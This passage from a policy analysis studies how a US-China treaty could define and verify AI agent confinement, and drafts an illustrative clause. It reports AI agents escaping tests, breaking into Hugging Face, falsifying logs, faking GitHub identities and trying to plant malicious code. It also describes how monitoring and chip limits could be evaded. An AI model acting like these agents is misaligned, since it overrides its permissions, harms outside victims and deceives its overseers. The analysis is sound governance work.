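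China and the United States also disagree about who would oversee the rule. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, wants the United Nations to have a central role. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, says dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An international inspectorate would therefore face American opposition even if both countries accepted the definition it would apply. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

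### Earlier attempts at a shared vocabulary

Rival states have agreed on shared terms before they could agree on limits. In 2015 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) published a glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms in four languages. A working group led by China had spent about three years on it, relying heavily on wording that treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency had already settled. The glossary was much less useful for concepts on which the five powers' strategies differ.

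An undefined phrase can help two leaders conclude a summit, but an inspector cannot use it to check compliance. "Strategic stability" is an example. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* warns in the rest of its title that the two governments do not define the phrase the same way. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they used it again in September.

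Unofficial experts can record that a word means different things in English and Chinese, which diplomats may prefer not to do. American and Chinese scientists produced a bilingual glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms in 2008. For AI, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on national security since 2019, and its participants published an initial set of jointly discussed terms in 2024. However, such experts cannot commit their governments. The AI dialogue also dealt mainly with military systems, whereas the agents in this year's incidents belonged to companies.

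These precedents suggest starting with the least contentious terms. The two governments could probably agree on "weights", "credential" and "scheduled job", since engineers in both countries use them in much the same way. "Control", "incident" and "authorised" would take longer, and a confinement clause depends on all three.

### The exemption for acts a state orders

Rival states would find it hard to agree on what "authorised" means because they break into one another's computers and do not intend to stop. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model carrying out most of the operation. China routinely denies such accusations and makes its own. A month earlier, its Ministry of State Security had accused the American National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps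 China's standard time, though that accusation did not concern AI agents.

A treaty banning every unpermitted entry by an agent would ban this kind of espionage when agents carry it out. Neither government is likely to sign one unless it expects to cheat or gets an exemption. Existing laws contain such exemptions. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not apply to lawfully authorised intelligence activity by US agencies, and the explanatory report to the Budapest Convention leaves lawful government acts outside the offences it describes.

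In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed to a narrower rule, that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The rule did not cover other espionage. That limit let both governments accept the rule, but whether a theft broke it depended on the theft's purpose, which the victim could not observe. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement.

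Agents make this harder, because the victim may not know whether anyone intended the intrusion. Suppose an agent from one country enters a power company's network in the other. If a spy agency ordered the intrusion, the exemption covers it. If the agent escaped from a badly configured test, the intrusion is a breach of confinement, though a much less hostile act. The victim's records could look the same either way. The government responsible can choose whichever explanation is less damaging to it. To protect one of its companies, it might even claim that an accident was a deliberate operation.

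A denial is therefore worth little. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in five such intrusions is ordered, and that the responsible government always calls them accidents. After hearing this, the victim should still put the chance of an order at 20%. The government could offer better evidence by opening the agent's logs. If it does so after 90% of real accidents, and manages to produce convincing false logs after 10% of ordered attacks, then

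P(ordered | logs opened) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 2.7%

and the chance of an order after a refusal rises to 69%. But governments and companies also have innocent reasons to keep logs secret. If they open them after only 30% of real accidents, a refusal raises the suspicion from 20% to just 24%. The exemption is workable only if states routinely give up some secrecy when they have nothing to hide.

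A misunderstanding is also most dangerous in this situation. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A hotline alone cannot give either government a reason to believe the other's assurances.

### What an inspector would need to see

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, and MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) concentrate on checking where the chips used for large-scale computing are and what they are running. Both treat the problem as partly solvable. Methods that rely on intrusive access by people are generally closer to use than those that would protect each side's secrets, which still need research and testing. Neither report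 is mainly about checking what an agent does to somebody else's computer.

To check custody of the weights, an inspector would start from an inventory of every copy, with its location and fingerprint. To confirm that a service runs the declared model, the inspector could rerun a random sample of past requests on the declared weights and compare the answers. If 1% of requests had secretly gone to another model whose answers were recognisably different, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The comparison has to allow for small differences, since the same model can give slightly different results on different chips.

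None of this would find a copy at an undeclared site. Arms inspectors have had an easier task because missiles are large. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They watched the gates for vehicles and containers large enough to hold a banned missile. A terabyte of weights fits on a pocket-sized drive, so gate checks would have to include every employee. Limits on outgoing traffic can slow a theft over the network, but they don't prevent someone from carrying out a drive.

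**Isolation.** The inspector needs a complete map of the connections out of the test environment, then a physical check that it is correct. If there should be no connection, a seal on an empty socket may be enough. If some traffic is allowed, a network tap, which copies or counts the data passing through a cable, can run continuously. A connection carrying 400 megabits per second would produce 4.3 terabytes a day. Most of it would be encrypted, so the tap could show when and where data went, but usually not what the agent had done.

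Developers would object to a rival's device on their network because it might collect secrets as well as evidence of a breach. In the 1990s, American, Russian and international experts worked on a similar problem for nuclear warheads and designed "information barriers", which measure a secret object and display only whether it passes. The network device could likewise report only that a forbidden connection had occurred. But both states would have to trust its hardware and software, and a developer could still run a forbidden test in another building.

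**Permission.** The inspector has to compare the agent's action log with the permissions it was granted. A developer could send the other state a fingerprint of each day's log without revealing the contents. If an incident later came to light, the developer would have to produce a log that matched the fingerprint. This would expose later changes to the log, but it would not prove that the log was complete or truthful when the developer took the fingerprint. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents in the July break-in tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. The software that writes the log therefore has to run where the agent cannot access it.

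This kind of inspection is also the most intrusive. The logs would contain details of customers' business and perhaps of intelligence work, and each state would want to remove the intelligence entries before the other saw the logs. A state allowed to withhold entries for that reason could also withhold evidence of accidents.

An inspector could test **revocability** without reading the agent's instructions. In a revocation drill, the inspector picks a running task at random, orders the company to end everything the agent has started, and measures how long it takes. A stricter version uses a test agent that creates a known number of accounts, keys and scheduled jobs, so the inspector can count what the company misses. If a company would fail on 5% of its tasks, drills on 59 randomly chosen tasks have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure.

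Drills are promising because they test what a company can do, and companies could practise them now. But drills need cooperation from cloud providers and hosting companies, and a company that knows a drill is coming can prepare. A company can also pass every drill on its declared agents while running undeclared ones.

| Definition | Main evidence | What could be ready soon | What would remain unknown |
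|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | Inventory, fingerprints, repeated requests | Checks of declared copies | Undeclared copies |
| Isolation | Map of connections, seals, network taps | Checks of a declared test site | Tests at other sites |
| Permission | Action logs and grants | Checks within one friendly country | Missing entries and secret state orders |
| Revocability | Register of resources, revocation drills | Drills on declared agents | Undeclared agents |

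The forecasts in the third column are judgements, since no two rival states have tried any of these methods on AI agents.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory every day, could help with all four definitions. They can read test plans, watch alerts arrive and ask an engineer why a server is missing from the map. Ten evaluators in each of ten laboratories, at an assumed $300,000 a year each, would cost $30 million a year, far less than one large data centre. Politics is a bigger obstacle than money, because the evaluators would learn how the models work and neither government would readily admit the other's citizens. Evaluators from the host country would be more acceptable to its government, but the rival would have to trust people whom that government could pressure.

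### Traces, and whom they point to

Agents that act on other organizations' systems are in one respect easier to police than stolen weights. The victim may find altered files, strange accounts or records of unusual traffic, and has a reason to look. In July, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. When someone copies weights, the only evidence may be an entry in the developer's own logs. An inspector checking the permission definition could therefore collect evidence from thousands of companies independent of the developer, while an inspector checking custody would depend almost entirely on the developer being inspected.

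To hold a state to its promise, an investigator who knows that something happened must still establish which machine the actions came from, which model generated them and on whose behalf. In the hosting example, the hosting company could identify the machine, the developer could link the model's calls to a key, and only the customer could explain why the agent was there. These companies are in three different countries. If the key was stolen, the developer's records would lead the investigator to an innocent customer.

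Nobody could identify Hugging Face's attacker until OpenAI matched the attack to its own test. If the developer had been in a rival state, its government could have kept the test records secret, and the public evidence might have led only to the unrelated companies whose machines the agents had used. When a model's weights are published, others can run the model themselves, and the developer may have no records of what they do with it. Identifying Kimi K3 in an attack, for example, would not show that Moonshot or China was involved.

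The incident channel could help with attribution if states used it early. A government that ordered a secret intrusion has little reason to reveal it before the victim notices, so an early warning is some evidence that the intrusion was an accident. A warning sent after the victim has gone public is much weaker evidence, because a spy agency that had been caught might send the same message.

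## How a treaty definition could be worded

A government can give an early warning only if it knows which events call for one, and that depends on how a treaty defines its terms. Negotiators may define a word however they like, even in a way engineers would not recognise. If they leave it undefined, it takes its ordinary meaning in context, according to the international conservation body IUCN's guide to a treaty on modified organisms. "Escape" has at least four ordinary meanings, so a treaty on agents could not safely leave it undefined. Drafters have faced similar problems with modified organisms, satellites and AI chips.

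### Contained use of modified organisms

States adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety in January 2000 to regulate the movement of living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seeds, between countries. An exporter normally needs the importing state's consent before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment. Organisms destined for "contained use" are exempt from this procedure if the use meets the importing state's standards, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Transit and Contained Use*.

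Article 3 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* defines contained use as an operation involving living modified organisms in "a facility, installation or other physical structure", where specific measures "effectively limit" the organisms' contact with the external environment and their impact on it.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's record of the negotiations describes three positions in early 1999. Many developing countries wanted the same rules for contained organisms as for all others. Some delegations wanted to exempt contained organisms from the consent procedure, and others wanted to leave them out of the Protocol. The argument over exempting "contained use" was harder to settle because the delegates had not yet agreed on what the term meant.

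IUCN reports that negotiators also disputed whether containment had to be physical or whether chemical or biological barriers would be enough. A biological barrier can be a property of the organism itself, such as a plant's inability to flower. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of a biological barrier is training that makes the model refuse to attack outsiders, and the equivalent of a physical wall is a machine with no network device.

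The Protocol's final text requires a physical structure but does not specify what kind of measures must operate inside it. Norwegian and Swiss laws, both older than the Protocol, require physical barriers, alone or combined with other kinds. A draft from UNECE (2005), the UN's economic commission for Europe, mentions "specific containment measures" but no structure. If a treaty on agents borrowed the Protocol's phrase "effectively limit", one state could rely on a filter, another could insist on a disconnected machine, and both could claim to comply.

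States later misfiled some import decisions under the exemption. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Transit and Contained Use of Living Modified Organisms* (2018), seven states had filed 30 import decisions as contained use, and the countries concerned had since relabelled ten of them as releases into the environment. The Protocol's compliance committee found that some of the filings did concern such releases, and it recommended a rule that a field trial is never contained use.

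The states adopted a weaker version. According to the Biosafety Clearing-House, a field trial counts as a release only if it falls outside the definition of contained use. This is circular, and it leaves each state to judge its own trials. Developers could similarly argue over whether an online test with a few filters takes place "in a sandbox".

Contained use is a reasonable model for training and testing agents but a poor one for products, because customers buy agents for their contact with the outside world. Unlike a seed in a locked greenhouse, an agent also has no single location, since its weights, harness and effects can be in three countries at once. An agent can also search for weaknesses in its confinement, which a plant cannot do.

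### Accidental movement across borders

Article 17 of the Protocol covers organisms that cross a border unintentionally. A state must notify affected or potentially affected states as soon as it knows of a release that may lead to such a crossing, if the organism is likely to significantly harm biological diversity. The notice should give the estimated quantity of organisms, the circumstances and date of the release, the possible harm and a contact point. The state must also consult the affected states immediately so that they can decide how to respond.

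The negotiators left "unintentional transboundary movement" undefined. The parties adopted an operational definition almost 17 years later, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unintentional transboundary movements and emergency measures (Article 17)* (2016). It covers an organism that has "inadvertently crossed the national borders" of the state where the release took place. A deliberate release can therefore lead to an unintentional movement, much as a customer can deliberately start an agent that later acts abroad in a way nobody wanted.

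IUCN expects disagreement over the words "when it knows". Others may infer a state's knowledge from the facts, and it is unclear whether a poor country should have to meet the same standard as one with advanced laboratories. IUCN answers that states must also monitor what happens under their jurisdiction, since otherwise the state that monitored least would have the fewest duties. The word "significant" causes less difficulty, as the International Law Commission takes it to mean more than detectable but not necessarily serious.

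If someone moves an organism across a border in breach of national biosafety rules, the Protocol also lets the affected state ask the state of origin to take it back or destroy it at its own expense. The equivalent for an agent would be closing the accounts and shutting down the servers it has left abroad.

Crossing a border is a poor trigger for a duty to notify, because a software agent may cross one with every web request. To be useful, the duty would have to depend on an unpermitted act or effect. Software agents are also harder to trace than modified plants, which a laboratory can often identify from their DNA. A deleted database may hold no evidence of which model gave the command.

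### The registry of space objects

Under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it in outer space or on a celestial body. Where the object goes does not affect who owns it. If it comes down outside the registering state, the finder's state must return it.

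Several states can be liable for damage caused by the same space object. Article VII, in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty*, names the state that launches the object, the state that procures the launch, and the state whose territory or facility is used. Under the later Registration Convention, as reproduced by the National Security Archive, only one of these states registers the object, and they must decide jointly which one.

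A treaty on agents could usefully copy this permanent link between an object and one state, but not the jurisdiction that goes with it. A state can keep jurisdiction over its satellite because no state owns the orbit. The rented server in the hosting example is in a country with its own courts and police, and the customer's state cannot lawfully switch it off without that country's consent. Registration can therefore make a state responsible for a server without giving that state the right to enter it.

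Scale is another problem, since launches are rare and easy to see, while an agent can open an account in seconds. Returning the object also makes little sense for software, because sending back a copy might not remove the original.

Larsen (2011), in *The Draft Space Protocol and Jurisdiction over Commercial Space Assets*, notes that the drafters of the space treaties concentrated on government operations and that the treaties did not change when private users arrived. A confinement treaty that mentioned only laboratories would already be out of date, because customers run their own harnesses.

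### A definition by numbers

Drafters can avoid words like "effectively" by setting a number. MIRI's draft treaty requires states to monitor every "covered chip cluster". In its original form, this meant any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belonged to the same set if they met any of three conditions:

- they were in the same place;
- the connections between their machines carried more than 25 gigabits per second in total;
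- they worked together over a network.

The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book from MIRI, would cover three servers with eight H100s each in one building. According to a note there, the limit is twice the one the book calls clearly safe. The drafters chose a connection speed of 25 gigabits per second because it is slower than the links AI developers normally use for training but faster than almost any home internet connection.

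MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a weakness in this definition. A cheat could hide thousands of chips in small groups, each below the limit, and train a model across all of them over ordinary internet connections. The draft already prohibited this, since the chips would be working together. But an inspector who found one group would see only a lawful number of chips, and its owner could deny having any others.

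MIRI therefore added a limit on memory. A group is now also covered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes in total, the amount in 16 H100s. This matters for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Nvidia's older A100 can have the same 80 gigabytes as an H100 but performs about 312 trillion operations per second instead of 990 trillion. The original wording would have let someone cheating keep 50 A100s together, with 4,000 gigabytes of memory, while the new wording allows at most 16.

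In MIRI's simulations, the change nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and required five times as many sites. That narrows the loophole but doesn't close it, as MIRI says it does. The simulations also extrapolate from smaller experiments, and MIRI relies on whistleblowers and inspections to find the sites. The new limit does little for custody, because a group just within the limit could still run a very large stolen model.

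If a confinement treaty exempted small agents, a principal could avoid it by running many small agents together, unless the treaty applied the size limit to their combined total. The parties would also need a quick way to revise the limit.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an original illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it. Its time limits are placeholders that the parties could put in an annex and revise.

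| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | A system consists of a model's weights, any harness that calls them, every process that either starts, directly or through another process, and any program that carries out their instructions without making its own decision. |
| Responsible party | The responsible party is the principal or, in training and testing, the body that ordered the work. Each system and each persistent resource has one responsible party. The state where that party has its seat answers for it. |
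| Weights | Whoever holds unpublished weights keeps every copy in a facility that a state has declared, and lets nobody copy or run them without permission. |
| Training and testing | In training, and in tests with its usual safeguards switched off, a system has no route to the open internet, either directly or through another machine. A test may use outside services only if the responsible party has listed them in advance and a person is watching who can stop the run. |
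| Outside actions | A system enters, uses or changes an account, file or machine that is closed to the public only with permission from its owner and from the principal. A password that the system finds is not permission unless the owner has said that anyone may use it. |
| Persistent resources | The responsible party lists, within 24 hours, every persistent resource that can run, cost money or give access, except those that end when a listed resource ends. Each listed resource ends after 30 days unless a person renews it. The responsible party can end all of them within 24 hours. |
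| Notification | A state notifies every other state where a breach has had or may have an effect, within 72 hours of the time when the responsible party knew of the breach. The responsible party knows whatever its monitoring has reported to its staff. |
| Exclusions | The rule on weights does not cover published weights. The clause does not cover an action against a named target that a state ordered in advance, or an act that breaches only a website's terms of use. |

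The definition of a system depends on what an agent has started, regardless of the technique it used. A list of forbidden techniques would probably contain many loopholes, and *Treaty-Following AI* warns that agents might exploit loopholes in a treaty whether or not their state has ordered them to.

The rule on the responsible party has to mention states because states do not normally answer for private companies. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that an agent's acts should count legally as those of the state that deploys it, but does not address private agents. The rule makes one state answerable for each system, which is simpler than the liability rule in space law. But a victim cannot turn to the developer's state if the principal's state refuses to help.

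For training and testing, the clause uses "no route" instead of "effectively limits" because an inspector can look for a route before anything goes wrong, whereas often the only proof that a barrier was ineffective is that something got through it. The words "through another machine" cover the package service that OpenAI's agents used in July.

If the rule on outside actions covers only closed resources, websites cannot put agents in breach by editing their terms. But the rule would also miss some bad conduct, including the message board on the German wiki and the false tip to the police. Drafters could add a ban on deception, but they would then need to define it.

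The list of persistent resources can be short. In the hosting example, it needs only two entries, the account and the copied key, because everything else ends when the account does. The list covers only things that can run, cost money or give access, so it leaves out sent emails, which nobody can undo.

The notification rule treats a company as knowing once it receives an alert, because "when it knows" is easy to dispute. This gives companies a reason not to monitor, since without monitoring they would rarely receive alerts. The wording "knew or should have known" would remove that incentive but make the timing easy to dispute again. A separate duty to monitor, like the one IUCN reads into the Cartagena Protocol, would probably be better.

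The exclusion for state orders applies only if the order named a target and was given in advance, so that a government cannot excuse an accident by approving it afterwards. A rival government would still find it hard to check when the order was given.

Each part could be looser or stricter:

| Part | A looser wording | A stricter wording | Who would object to the clause as written |
|---|---|---|---|
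| System | "The model" alone would miss the nightly job | "Everything an agent causes" would include a competitor's price cut | Companies whose software obeys other people's agents |
| Responsible party | "The user" would catch the employee but not the company | Adding the developer would catch those who sell to careless customers | States with many customers and few developers |
| Weights | "Machines the developer controls" would allow rented machines anywhere | Including published weights would put China and the United States in breach at once | Companies that install models on customers' servers |
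| Training and testing | "Effective measures" might allow a mere instruction to stay offline | "No physical connection" would stop evaluators from calling a model remotely | Evaluators who want realistic tests |
| Outside actions | "Without causing damage" would let agents enter and read private files | Enforcing every site's terms would catch shopping assistants | Shops that want to keep agents out |
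| Persistent resources | A duty to end things on request would miss whatever nobody remembers | "Nothing may outlast the task" would ban websites built by agents | Small firms and private users, who would have to keep lists |
| Notification | "Significant harm" would miss most early warnings | Including breaches at home would reveal failed tests to a rival | Developers and intelligence agencies |
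| Exclusions | "Any operation a state ordered" would excuse accidents during it | No exclusion would ban espionage by agents | States that expect to be victims of espionage |

### The clause applied to four cases

The results below assume that every country involved had accepted the clause. In the hosting example, the customer has made no preparations.

| | Hosting example | Hugging Face break-in | AISI's online tests | Kimi K3 |
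|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that answers | The customer's | United States | United Kingdom | United States |
| Weights | Complies | Unclear | Complies | Excluded |
| Training and testing | Does not apply | Breach | Breach in all 122 runs | Unclear |
| Outside actions | Probably a breach | Breach | Breach for some acts | Probably complies |
| Persistent resources | Breach | Breach | Probably a breach | Complies |
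| Notification | Required | Unclear | Required | Not required |

In the hosting example, the clause handles what the agent leaves behind fairly well. The customer is in breach because nobody lists the account or the key. If the customer lists both and keeps the login, it complies with this part of the clause, and the job stops after 30 days unless somebody renews it.

Under this definition, governments would have to notify each other about absurdly minor breaches. If the developer's terms forbid sharing keys, the agent commits a breach by putting a copy on the rented server. Once the customer knows, the customer's government has 72 hours to send a formal notice to the developer's government. The parties could fix this by letting companies settle harmless breaches of permission among themselves, but someone would have to decide which breaches are harmless.

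The clause covers the main failures in the Hugging Face break-in regardless of what the agents intended. The test had an indirect route to the internet, the agents entered closed systems, and a key they left behind let later agents regain administrator access.

It is unclear whether the United States would have had to notify another country of the attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the duty would have applied only if the attack had affected, or might have affected, someone in that country. If the duty had also covered domestic breaches, the United States would have had to give notice by early June, more than a month before the attack, because OpenAI's staff noticed disallowed internet access in late May. The stricter wording is much more useful in this case, but the United States would be reluctant to report every failed sandbox to China.

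In its tests, AISI gave its agents access to the whole internet instead of a list of services, so every run breaches the rule on testing. That result is harsh but defensible, because nobody could know in advance which runs would be harmless. AISI could have complied by listing the permitted services and having the runs watched by someone who could stop them.

The result for outside actions is harder to defend. The rule protects only closed resources, so it covers the use of another laboratory's token but not the invented identities on GitHub, a deception most people would consider at least as bad.

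This case also shows why the exclusion should require a named target. AISI is a government body, so under the looser wording the United Kingdom could have claimed that the state ordered the whole test, including the agents' attempt to put malicious code into a stranger's project. The clause as written prevents that claim because nobody had named the project as a target.

Under this definition, the United States is responsible for the escape of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, because an American firm ordered the test. This is sensible, since Moonshot, the model's developer, had no control over the sandbox, and China would probably welcome it. China would be responsible if a Chinese firm tested an American model and it escaped.

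The clause does not settle whether the test had to be offline. The rule applies when a model's "usual safeguards" are off, and a model with published weights may have no usual safeguards, because everyone who downloads it can run it differently. The drafters should extend the rule to every test of a model's ability to attack computer systems, whatever its safeguards. This would also require more isolation for ordinary security research on published models, which small firms and universities often do with little money.

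No one has to tell Moonshot or the Chinese government what happened, either. The model took its answers from GitHub, an American site, during a test by an American firm, so the incident may have had no effect abroad. Moonshot could still use the information to improve its next model. A duty to inform the developer would be a small burden, though a tester might hesitate to show a rival country's company exactly how the model got out.
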